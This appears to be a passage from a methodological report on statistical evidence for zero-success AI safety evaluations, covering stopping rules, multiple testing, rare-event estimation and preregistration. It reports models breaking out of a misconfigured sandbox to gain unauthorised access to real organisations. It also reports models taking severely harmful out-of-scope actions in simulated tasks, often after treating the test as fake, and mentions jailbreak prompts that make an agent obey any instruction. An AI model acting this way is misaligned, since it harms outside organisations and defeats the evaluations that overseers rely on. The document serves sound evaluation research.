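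Zhou and colleagues go further and let auditors choose each test case based on earlier results. If the auditor finds a group of inputs on which the model performs too badly, the model is not robust. Finding no such group is little evidence of robustness unless the search strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists. The developer also can't estimate an average rate from cases picked for their difficulty, so red-team attempts should not be added to the 299 runs.

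### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI's free software package optstop instead stops testing when a Bayesian interval for the score is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested it on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 2,000 planned trials. Using optstop would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials while changing the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

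In those tests, the interval had to be narrower than 5 points, but an interval just under that width can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 4%. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which announced the software, acknowledges that early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. For estimated rates below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it. The lowest rate in Pilditch's nine combinations was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

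Even with the safeguard, optstop controls the precision of an estimate, not the risk of a false pass. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the stopping rule doesn't change what a Bayesian interval means, but it can invalidate a guaranteed error rate. A developer making a zero-success claim should therefore complete the planned runs even if optstop would end them sooner. In "shadow mode", the software records where it would have stopped but lets the evaluation finish.

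Any early stop also makes the order of the runs important. If the team starts with the kind of network the agent most readily refuses to attack, the agent may pass after 307 clean runs without being tested on the others. Pilditch therefore requires a random order. Dependence between runs is also a problem. If one leaked password led to two successes, the agent would need about 500 further clean runs to pass, or would fail outright. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for factory inspection, assumes that defects occur independently. If one fault may cause several defects in the same item, it recommends counting the item once.

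### Twenty tasks at once

Developers usually test more than one harmful task. Suppose a developer tests 20, each with a 1% threshold and 299 runs. How the developer will use the results determines whether the 5% risk of wrongly passing each task needs to be corrected for the number of tasks.

If the agent must pass all 20 tests before release, no correction for multiple tests is needed. Suppose its true success rate is 1% on one task and zero on the rest. To be released, it must have no successes in 299 runs on that one task, and the chance of that is 5%. If its true rate is above zero on more of the tasks, a false pass is less likely.

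The problem is that a safe agent will usually fail. With a true rate of 0.1% on every task, it has a 74% chance of passing each test but only a 0.3% chance of passing all 20, if the results are independent. Allowing a few successes in longer tests makes a pass much more likely:

| Plan for each task | Chance that the safe agent passes all 20 |
|---|---|
| 299 runs, no successes allowed | 0.3% |
| 473 runs, at most one | 18% |
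| 628 runs, at most two | 59% |
| 773 runs, at most three | 85% |

The last plan takes 15,460 runs, and its 5% guarantee applies only to an agent that passes all 20 tests. A developer who can't do that many runs may be tempted to release the agent after it passes 17, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The developer might instead publish a list of the tasks on which the agent passed, each as a separate claim. If the true rate is 1% on all 20 tasks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly appear on the list. The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated risk by the number of claims, so each test has a tolerated risk of 0.05 / 20, or 0.25%. That raises the number of clean runs required per task from 299 to 597, and keeps the chance of any false claim on the list at or below 5% even if the results for different tasks are related. The chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1%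 passes a given test drops from 74% to 55%.

The number of runs needed per task grows slowly as claims are added, reaching 757 for 100 claims. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, describe similar logarithmic growth when auditors monitor several streams of data with the Bonferroni correction.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer the Simes correction, which is less strict. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and gives a positive result if any p-value is at most its rank times α/m. If all 20 tests are clean after 299 runs, every p-value is 0.0495. The limit for the p-value ranked 20th is 0.05, so the result is positive. But this result rejects only the possibility that all 20 rates are 1% or higher. To publish a claim about each task, the developer needs a method that controls errors across the whole list, such as Bonferroni.

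Error risks also add up when one claim depends on several estimates. If a developer combines two upper bounds, each with a 5% risk of error, the combined claim may be wrong up to 10% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues give the general rule that if the two estimates have error risks α1 and α2, the combined claim has a confidence of at least 1 − (α1 + α2). A developer who wants 95% confidence overall could therefore allow each estimate a 2.5% risk.

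## When the rate is too low to test by counting

If the developer could accept only a 1% chance of one database theft in a year, it would need a threshold of 1 in 200,000. Meeting that threshold would take about 599,000 runs without a success, or 137 years of agent time at two hours per run. Running thousands of agents at once would finish the test sooner but wouldn't reduce its cost.

### The lowest rate a test can reach

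Kaur gives a formula for the harm rate below which a zero is too weak to matter, even in the largest test a developer could afford:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N_max × (1 − r))

N_max is the number of independent trials in that largest test. The ratio r is the acceptable harm rate divided by the unsafe one, so r = 0.5 means an acceptable model does harm half as often as an unsafe one. As in Kaur's rule for releasing a model, τ is the likelihood ratio that the zero result must reach, so τ = 0.5 means the result must at least halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

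If an unsafe model does harm at rate p, each clean trial multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − p) / (1 − rp), which is close to 1 − p(1 − r) when p is small. After N_max clean trials, the combined factor is about e^(−N_max × p × (1 − r)). Setting this equal to τ and solving for p gives the formula for p_min.

With 100,000 trials and both τ and r at 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. But halving the odds is a low standard. If a regulator required τ = 0.01, with r still at 0.5, the boundary would rise to 9.2 in 100,000. Setting r to 0 and τ to 0.05 turns the formula into 3 / N_max, which is the rule of three. By that standard, a developer who can run only 500 trials can't support any threshold below about 0.6%.

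Kaur assumes that the trials are roughly independent, that the scoring rule stays fixed and that the true rate is one of the two being compared. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims novelty only for its implications for test design. The harm rates in the examples are assumptions, because developers have published few estimates for their strongest models. The limit of 100,000 trials is also an assumption, and is far too high for a two-hour agent task.

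Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary. If a developer suspects that one does, Kaur wants the developer to say that zero successes can't certify safety for that danger and to name the other evidence it relies on. Campaigns that sharply separate safe from unsafe models would also lower the boundary.

### A clean sheet or one failure

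Kaur compares the evidence from a clean sheet, a test with no harmful outputs, with that from a single harmful output. The following likelihood ratios are for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. Values below 1 favour the acceptable model, and values above 1 favour the unsafe one.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
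| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If an unsafe model produces harmful outputs on 1% of prompts and an acceptable model on 0.5%, then 520 prompts would produce an average of about five harmful outputs from the unsafe model and two or three from the acceptable one. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence that the model is not the unsafe one, and even seeing exactly one favours the acceptable model. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, neither model would usually produce any, so seeing none barely changes the odds that the model is unsafe. Seeing one still nearly doubles those odds, because the unsafe model is twice as likely to produce a harmful output on any given prompt.

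The two results carry equal evidence when the clean sheet multiplies the odds by √r and the single failure multiplies them by 1/√r. With r = 0.5, these factors are 0.71 and 1.41. The harm rate at which this happens is

p× ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r))

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.23% for the developer's 299 runs. Below that rate, one theft would be stronger evidence than 299 clean runs.

This comparison is between two rates. Kaur warns against mixing it with the much stronger evidence that a reproduced success gives against a claim of inability. At a harm rate of 0.1%, mixing them would make one failure look 18 times as informative as a result with no failures, when the correct figure is 1.7.

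### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, or about 2 per 100,000 runs. At this average rate, a test of 1,000 runs would show no such incidents 98% of the time.

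The average rate across all 141,006 runs probably doesn't describe any actual test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A model in a sealed environment can't reach a real company unless it breaks out, but a model in a faulty one may do so often. Suppose that only 100 of the runs combined an open connection with the other conditions that led to the incidents. The three incidents involved six runs, so the rate under those conditions would be 6%. A thousand runs under the same conditions would produce about 60 cases, while a thousand sealed runs would produce none and wouldn't test how the model behaves when it finds an open connection.

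The six runs were also not independent, because four of them repeated the same evaluation and reached the same organisation. Counting runs instead of incidents would double the average rate without adding much evidence.

The choice of denominator matters even more. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in transcripts that its July search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incident as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than 1 in 100 million, over 2,000 times lower than the July figure.

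Anthropic also built simulated tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Across eight models, the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action ranged from 12% to 82%. Anthropic thinks these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. In every harmful run it reviewed, the model had also treated the simulated situation as fake in some way.

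Even at a rate of 12%, 24 runs would have a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. A developer who thinks of the right conditions may therefore need very few runs to find it. To estimate the rate in real use, the developer must multiply the measured rate by the share of real tasks in which those conditions arise. Anthropic says it doesn't know that share.

### Forecasting from the most vulnerable prompts

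When a developer can't run enough trials, it can rely on an assumption instead. It can test the assumption by preregistering a prediction for a rate high enough to measure by counting, but it must still trust that the assumption holds at lower rates.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that the most vulnerable prompts follow a regular pattern as their number grows. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. For a specific sentence, they can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the sentence never appears in a test. The forecast has four steps:

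1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.

For example, suppose the highest probability, p, is typically 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000. A test with one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no successes.

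Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, mostly for requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A factor of ten is a large error if the developer has to decide whether a rate is above a threshold, but recording only a pass or fail for each of 1,000 prompts would give no forecast.

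The method fails if the evaluation misses a whole class of dangerous prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses this case as a rare component of the data that appears in deployment but not in the evaluation. If the agent always obeys a kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind. The fitted line then describes only the other requests, but a deployment with 100,000 requests will contain about ten of the dangerous kind. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and they do not study attackers who adapt.

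The method would be hard to use in the running example. A database theft has no single sentence whose probability the developer can calculate, so measuring an elicitation probability would take many two-hour runs of the same template. If every template showed zero successes, the developer would have no scores to fit a line to. Jones and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem when they estimated probabilities by sampling responses, and they raised the number of responses per prompt from 100 to 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced the behaviour.

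For short answers, a developer could use measurements on 1,000 prompts to forecast the result for 10,000, register that forecast with the largest error it will accept, and then measure all 10,000. An error above that limit would refute the assumption behind the forecast before the developer used it to forecast the result for a million prompts.

### Sampling from a less safe model

A developer can also make the behaviour more common and then correct for having done so. This is the idea behind importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activations so that it complies more often. They sample answers from that version and multiply each harmful one by a weight:

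weight = probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

The average weight across all the samples, with harmless answers counted as 0, estimates the real model's harm rate. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each such answer is 1,000 times less likely from the real model. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, it would take about 30,000 answers from the real model to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

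Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from these 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The estimate depends on the unsafe version producing every kind of harmful answer the real model might give, often enough for each to appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues can mix the two models so that no answer is impossible, but one kind could still be too rare to turn up, and the estimate would then usually be too low. Their check is also weak for rates far below 1 in 10,000, because even 10,000 real answers would seldom contain a success to compare with.

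Each estimate also applies to only one prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. The method needs access to the model's internals. For a two-hour agent run, the weight would be a product of ratios over many thousands of words, so a few runs with huge weights would probably dominate the estimate.

Earlier work varied the prompts instead of the answers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a chosen word would be the model's likeliest output. Its importance sampling methods searched for prompts that triggered the word. If the search failed, the estimate was likely to be zero, even if some prompts did trigger the word.

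Wu and Hilton instead measured the model's activations, split each into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. A thousand measurements then give a million combinations, some of which may trigger the word even if none of the original prompts did. The method makes up for the missing trials by assuming that the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that it ensures only that the parts are uncorrelated, and find that it tends to overestimate rare outputs.

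Parulekar and Liu use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of cases reach the first level, and 10% of the cases at each level reach the next, then 1 in 100,000 reach the fifth. At each level, the method keeps the cases closest to the rare event and generates new ones from them. The new cases come from a fitted model of the activations, so the estimate depends on how well that model describes rare cases.

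On models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial system, splitting often beat recombination when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer using such an estimate for a safety claim should therefore preregister both the estimator and how its errors will be scored.

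To test importance sampling, the developer could register an estimate that one prompt produces a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and then collect 100,000 answers to it from the real model. If the estimate is right, about ten answers should be harmful, and there is only a 2.5% chance that the count will fall outside the range 4 to 17. A count outside that range would be good evidence that the estimate is wrong.

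### Testing the steps of a task

The theft in the running example requires the agent to enter the network, obtain a password, reach the database and copy it out. A developer can test these steps, called milestones, separately by starting the agent from a prepared state before each one. An agent that can't complete a necessary step can't complete the theft. But 299 runs of one step without a success only lower the upper bound on the success rate for the whole task to 1%. To claim a much lower rate, the developer has to multiply the rates of several steps.

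Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give an example with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, this record is compatible with a success rate of 8.8% on every milestone. The chance of completing all four in a row would then be 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing the whole task would take about 61,000 runs with no successes, instead of 40 short ones.

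The risk in real use also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. Suppose the developer wants at most a 1% chance that the agent ever finishes. The 40 clean runs support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten attempts if it keeps each milestone it has passed. An attacker who can save a stolen password and return the next day is closer to the second case.

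These figures rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Whatever has happened earlier in a real attack, the agent's chance of passing a milestone must be no higher than its chance from the prepared state. The agent must also be unable to skip a milestone or find another route. The test doesn't check whether these conditions hold.

The assumption fails if the same hidden factor affects every step. Suppose 8.8% of attackers know a prompt that makes the agent obey any instruction, and it refuses everyone else. The agent would pass every milestone for the same 8.8% of attackers, so its rate for the whole theft would also be 8.8%, about 1,500 times the rate that multiplication gives. An agent that refuses harmful requests may well behave like this, because the decision to comply often carries over from one step to the next. Multiplication is easier to defend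 when the obstacle is technical skill, although an agent that has explored the network may still do better at the last step than one that starts there.

A developer can test the assumption on a version of the agent without safeguards, or on an easier network. If that agent passes the four milestones 50%, 40%, 30% and 50% of the time, multiplying those rates gives a predicted completion rate of 3% for the whole task, or about 9 of 299 runs. The developer could register that prediction and count it as refuted if the agent completes 16 or more runs, since a true rate of 3% would produce that many only about 2% of the time.

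### Borrowing evidence from earlier models

A Bayesian analysis can use runs from earlier models as partial evidence about a new one. Suppose earlier versions of the agent had no successes in 3,000 runs and the new version has had none in 299. Starting from a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit on the new version's success rate is 0.99% if the old runs are ignored. It falls to 0.50% if each old run counts as a tenth of a new one, and to 0.09% if each counts fully.

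Counting runs from old models assumes that the new model resembles them, and the weight represents how closely. The 299 clean runs can't show whether a weight of a tenth is too high. Even at full weight, a threshold of 1 in 200,000 would still need about 600,000 clean runs across all the versions.

This assumption failed badly in Anthropic's simulated tasks. Four models in the Claude 4 series took severely harmful actions in 21% to 39% of runs, but Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Anthropic had left some alignment exercises out of that model's training, partly because they seemed to make it lazy, and now believes that the omission contributed to the higher rate. Its alignment tests at the time had shown only a small decline, within the variation between earlier training runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs, so a prior based on Mythos 5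 would have been too high for them.

Before testing a new model, the developer could use results from earlier models to register a prediction about a related behaviour that is common enough to count. Based on the Claude 4 results, it might have predicted harmful actions in at most 75 of 150 runs. Mythos 5's rate corresponds to 123 of 150, which would have refuted the prediction and removed the case for using the earlier models' runs. If the prediction holds, the developer has some reason to use those runs as evidence about the rarer behaviour, but a change in training could still affect one behaviour and not the other.

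## Registering the plan and reporting the result

Once a developer has chosen the threshold, number of runs and analysis, the plan for the running example fits on about one page. The plan below combines the choices from earlier sections. The version number, pilots and results are imaginary.

### The plan

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | When asked to, the agent copies the customer database out of the simulated company network in fewer than 1% of runs |
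| Agent | Version 4.2 with safeguards on; settings and system prompt attached word for word |
| Limits | Command line and web browser, two hours and 10 million tokens per run, one attempt, no human help |
| Prompts | 314 variants of the request and network, drawn at random from a pool of 1,200 and set aside before the pilots |
| Pilots | 90 runs on 30 other variants, with six prompts and two sets of tools; no thefts. The test uses the prompt and tools with which the agent got furthest |
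| Trial | One run per variant, from a restored network and without notes from earlier runs. Refusals and runs that reach a limit count as trials |
| Success | The outside server's log shows that the whole database arrived |
| Check on the log | Engineers copy the database out by hand 59 times, by every route listed in an annex. The log must record all 59 |
| Positive control | A version of the agent without safety training must steal the database in at least 10 of 20 runs on other variants |
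| Sample size | 314 valid runs, with no successes allowed |
| Bound | One-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound, divided by 0.95 to allow for thefts that the log misses |
| Invalid runs | Those in which the network monitor shows the outgoing connection down for more than a minute. The team repeats them, up to 60 times in all. A theft in an invalid run still rules out a pass, and so does a run that the agent itself broke |
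| Stopping | After 314 valid runs, whatever the results, or when the repeats run out |
| Verdicts | No successes: supported. One to six: undecided. Seven or more: refuted |
| Exceptions | No verdict if the log check or the positive control fails. Undecided if the count is zero but the agent recognised the test in more than 31 runs, or if there are too few valid runs |

The plan uses 314 runs, 15 more than the usual 299, to allow for a log that misses up to 5% of thefts. An agent with a true theft rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of completing all the runs without a theft. At a true rate of exactly 1%, that chance is 4.3%, and the risk of refuting the claim is 4.0%. The runs take 628 hours of agent time, not counting the control and any repeats.

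Under the plan, the pilots do not use the test variants, because a team that tunes its set-up on the test data can no longer trust the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, lists tuning on the test data among the most common and serious mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. The 314 test variants are 26% of the pool, which is within that range.

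### What each result allows the developer to say

If the checks succeed and the agent never steals the database, the report can say:

> Version 4.2 stole the database in 0 of 314 runs. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is just under 1.0%. This supports our registered claim that the rate is below 1% for this pool of requests and networks, with safeguards on.

It can't say that the agent is unable to steal databases, or that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

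If one run ends in a theft, the wording changes to:

> Version 4.2 stole the database in 1 of 314 runs. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1.6%, so the test does not settle our registered claim that the rate is below 1%.

Leading with the observed rate of 0.3%, which is well below the 1% threshold, could mislead readers, because an agent with a true rate of 1% would show one theft or none in 18% of such tests. The developer can register another test with fresh variants, as long as the new report also describes this test, because an agent at the threshold has about an 8% chance of passing at least one of the two.

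In the third case, a certificate expires and the outgoing connection fails during runs 101 to 140. None of the 314 runs ends in a theft, but those 40 could not have. The monitor marks them invalid and the team repeats them. If the repeats produce no thefts either, the report can say:

> Version 4.2 stole the database in 0 of 314 valid runs. Another 40 runs were invalid because the outgoing connection had failed, and we repeated them under a registered rule. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is just under 1.0%. This supports our registered claim that the rate is below 1% for this pool with safeguards on.

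If the team can't afford the repeats, it has 274 valid runs and an upper bound of 1.1%, so the verdict is undecided.

### Where to keep the record

The simplest method is to upload the plan to a public registry, which dates it and keeps a copy that the authors can't edit. Vaccaro recommends the Open Science Framework, which hosts more than 100,000 public registrations, and also mentions the simpler AsPredicted. If publishing the prompts early would leak them into a model's training data, the developer can use a registry that keeps the plan private until a set date.

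Some plans should not become public. A plan for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons might list the exact steps that the model must explain. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute run a secure registration track for uplift studies. Independent experts would review the method before data collection, and only approved auditors could read the plan. The review would also give the developer a chance to fix a weak test, which an ordinary registry doesn't offer.

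A developer can also split the plan into a public record and a sealed annex. The claim, threshold, number of runs and verdicts are rarely dangerous to publish, so they can go in the public record. The prompts and task details can go in the annex, which the public record identifies by its cryptographic hash.

### What a hash proves

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A developer can use it as follows:

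1. Save the final plan as a file and add a long random string. Without it, someone could recover a short plan by guessing the text and hashing each guess.
2. Calculate the hash and send it to an outside service that records the date.
3. Run the test.
4. Release the file with the results, or show it to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and compares.

PRML, a registration format described in a funding request on Manifund, automates most of this. It puts nine fields into a file and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. The file's layout is fixed because even an extra space would change the hash. Anyone with the file can check it offline.

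A matching hash proves that the text existed on the recorded date and has not changed since, but not that the runs came later. A team could finish its test on Monday, write and hash a plan on Tuesday to fit the results, and publish the plan and results a month later. PRML's developer says the format's main technical gap is that it does not link the record to evidence from the run.

The hash also can't show whether the team ran pilots or registered other plans. A team could hash ten copies of the plan above, each with a different prompt, then reveal only one whose test showed no successes. A registry can make this harder by listing every record under the developer's name, including sealed ones.

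A fixed plan can still contain a bad measurement. Maiorano (2026), in *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would refuse attacks after an input filter had been switched off. The study fixed its 45 base prompts before the first run and checked their hash before each run. The main grader, which looked for set refusal phrases, classified 0% of attacks as blocked in all five categories, which refuted the prediction that the model would block some. But when a language model graded one group of rewritten attacks, it classified 56% to 100% of them as blocked. The hash check confirmed that the prompts had not changed, but it could not detect refusals that the main grader had missed.

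### Vaccaro's template for the plan

Vaccaro's template requires enough detail for another researcher to repeat the experiment. The researcher has to give the model's exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, because a provider may release several versions under the name "GPT-4". The date of access is also required if the model runs on someone else's servers, as are the full prompts, generation settings, limits on tokens and retries, and rules for refused or malformed answers. If another model scores the answers, the researcher must also specify its version and prompt, and a procedure for handling disagreements.

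In the section on pilots, researchers list the prompts and models they tried and say whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro doesn't treat a long list as misconduct, since trying out prompts is often a normal part of design. In the imaginary plan above, the team discloses that it tried six prompts and kept the one that brought an agent with the right tools closest to a theft.

Researchers who want to show that a result holds across several models must name all the models beforehand and report the results for each one. They can also register a design in stages, with rules for how the results of one stage determine the next. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researchers add 500 tokens of context.

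Finally, the researcher signs a statement that data collection has not begun. The template is for behavioural experiments, so a developer claiming zero successes should check that its decision rule also covers the acceptance number, the positive control and the undecided verdict.

### Kaur's table for the report

Kaur proposes 22 fields to complete for each model and harm category before a result with no harmful outputs enters a safety case. Here they are in shortened form, filled in for the first outcome above:

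| Fields | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm category; procedure | Database theft on request; fixed set of variants |
| Trial unit; trials; successes | One two-hour run; 314; 0 |
| Answers per prompt; correlation; effective sample size | 1; not needed; 314 |
| Exact upper bound; bound adjusted for clustering | 0.95%; the same |
| Smallest difference of interest; power | 0.1% against 1%; 73% |
| Likelihood ratio required | 0.1, from a loss ratio of 10 and even prior odds |
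| Success rate if the agent is unsafe; if it is acceptable | 1%; 0.1% (both assumed) |
| Evidence per run; likelihood ratio reached | 0.013 bits (one bit halves the odds); 0.058 |
| Claim allowed | Risk of a false pass below 5% |
| Match to real use; consistency when reworded; new kinds of attack | Not measured |
| Position relative to the lowest testable rate | Above it |

The likelihood ratio in the table, 0.058, is below the developer's limit of 0.1, so the result should satisfy the developer. The regulator in Kaur's earlier example, whose limit was 0.01, would ask for more evidence.

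In the row for success rates, the entry for an unsafe model should be 1%, because the claim is about an agent that steals the database once in 100 runs. Kaur wants developers to measure the unsafe model's rate on a positive control. If the control steals the database in 16 of 20 runs, entering 80% would make the 314 clean runs look like overwhelming evidence of safety, when they would be overwhelming evidence only that the agent is not like the control.

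Kaur's claim that developers already hold all the data the table requires is true of the counts, but three fields in the example are empty because they need tests on real requests, reworded requests and unfamiliar attacks. Readers still learn more from an empty field than from a report that doesn't mention the subject.

Current reports leave out even basic information. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. None gave the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent. Of the nine public uplift evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four give no sample size and only one has released data.

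### Recording a change of plan

Suppose that after 200 runs without a theft, an engineer discovers that a wrong setting ended each one at 90 minutes instead of two hours. Shorter runs make a theft less likely, so the team can't count them towards a pass. The other 114 runs alone would give an upper bound of 2.7%. The team can repeat the 200 variants with the correct limit and keep the registered analysis. A theft in any of the short runs would still have ruled out a pass.

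The report should give the date of the change, what the plan required, what actually happened, which results the team had seen, and how the change affects the verdict. Vaccaro accepts departures from a plan if researchers disclose and justify them. For a zero-success claim, the following rules would protect the verdict:

- If the people making the change could not see the results, or the change can only make a pass harder, the result still counts as a test of the registered claim.
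- If they had seen the results and the change makes a pass easier, the original analysis decides the verdict. The report can give the new analysis beside it, labelled as exploratory.
- If the fault makes the original analysis impossible, the developer needs a new plan and new runs.

Hong and colleagues changed their biology trial before learning which participants had used AI, so the first rule would apply to those changes.

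*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third, run pilots in the fourth, and explore the data in the fifth. They may then adjust the analysis before carrying out the planned analysis, but the final report has to explain every departure from the plan. This suits a team that wants a broad picture of a model, but a zero-success test needs a stricter order, in which the team should run pilots before registration and record the verdict under the registered plan before it explores anything.

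PRML's funding page has a good example of a change made openly. The developer had promised to stop expanding the project unless another evaluation framework adopted the format by December 1, 2026. The deadline is now February 1, 2027, and a single paid contract is enough to meet the test. A correction on the page states both the old and new terms, so readers can see that the test has become easier to pass.

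### How far registration has spread

Official guidance has begun to recommend preregistration but doesn't yet cover tests like the running example. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Under its definition, a team reviews and approves both the experiments and drafts of the results report before it starts setting up the model for testing. The three imaginary statements above are drafts of this kind.

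But the definition appears only in the document's glossary, and the steps in its main text don't include filing a plan with anyone outside the team. The guidance also excludes tests of agents, red-teaming and studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, although it says many of its practices apply to agents too.

The network's guidance builds on a draft of voluntary practices from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST announced the draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The network's document, from July, still links to the January draft, not a final version. According to the PRML page on Manifund, the draft explicitly compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

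The same page reports two further signs of interest. A 48-author paper on auditing advanced AI recommends registering test protocols before the results are known. Evaluation Cards, a format for describing benchmarks, has a field for preregistration and allows for hashes of private plans. When the project examined 635 benchmarks, the field was filled in for 0.0% of them, which means none, since even one would have rounded to 0.2%.

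PRML's developer has an interest in showing that evaluators want registration and lack a tool for it, so these reports deserve some caution. An empty field also doesn't prove that nobody registered a plan, because whoever filled in the card may not have known about one. The developer's own count, which is easier to check, covers 29 case studies from a Singapore programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could work out the rule for passing in only three of them, and only one gave an explicit number.

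Some researchers do register their plans. Gringras did so for the scaffolding experiments, Hong and colleagues for their biology trial, and the team at OpenAI for its forecasts of model behaviour. These were research projects, and no developer's decision to release a model formally depended on them.

A public plan is also not always a registration. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out how the agency would test AI risks in a programme that included model testing and red-teaming, and a later report on the work (NIST, 2025) cites the plan. Readers can therefore compare the two, but to know whether the plan limited the analysis, they would also need the version in force when data collection began.

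### Who can hold a developer to its plan

Registering a plan takes little time compared with 628 hours of agent time. Thinking the plan through and having an outsider review it take longer, and the review could delay a release. Vaccaro also acknowledges that preregistration sometimes obliges researchers to report an analysis they later recognise as second best. These drawbacks seem small when a test will determine whether a model is released. They matter more to independent evaluators with little money, and the International Network leaves open which practices such evaluators should prioritise.

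A developer testing its own agent controls the runs, the logs and the decision to publish. A registry can show that the developer registered a test and never reported it, but it can't make the developer report the test or reveal runs that took place before registration.

A regulator, customer or insurer who needs the result has more power, because they can refuse to accept a safety claim without a dated plan and a full account of the runs. Research funders and journals can do the same for academic work, and Vaccaro points out that US health research already works this way for clinical trials. PRML's developer is waiting for a first organisation to require the format before accepting an evaluation. One assurance firm has objected that its own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may be enough for a client who trusts the firm, but an outsider would still need evidence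 of when the criteria were fixed.

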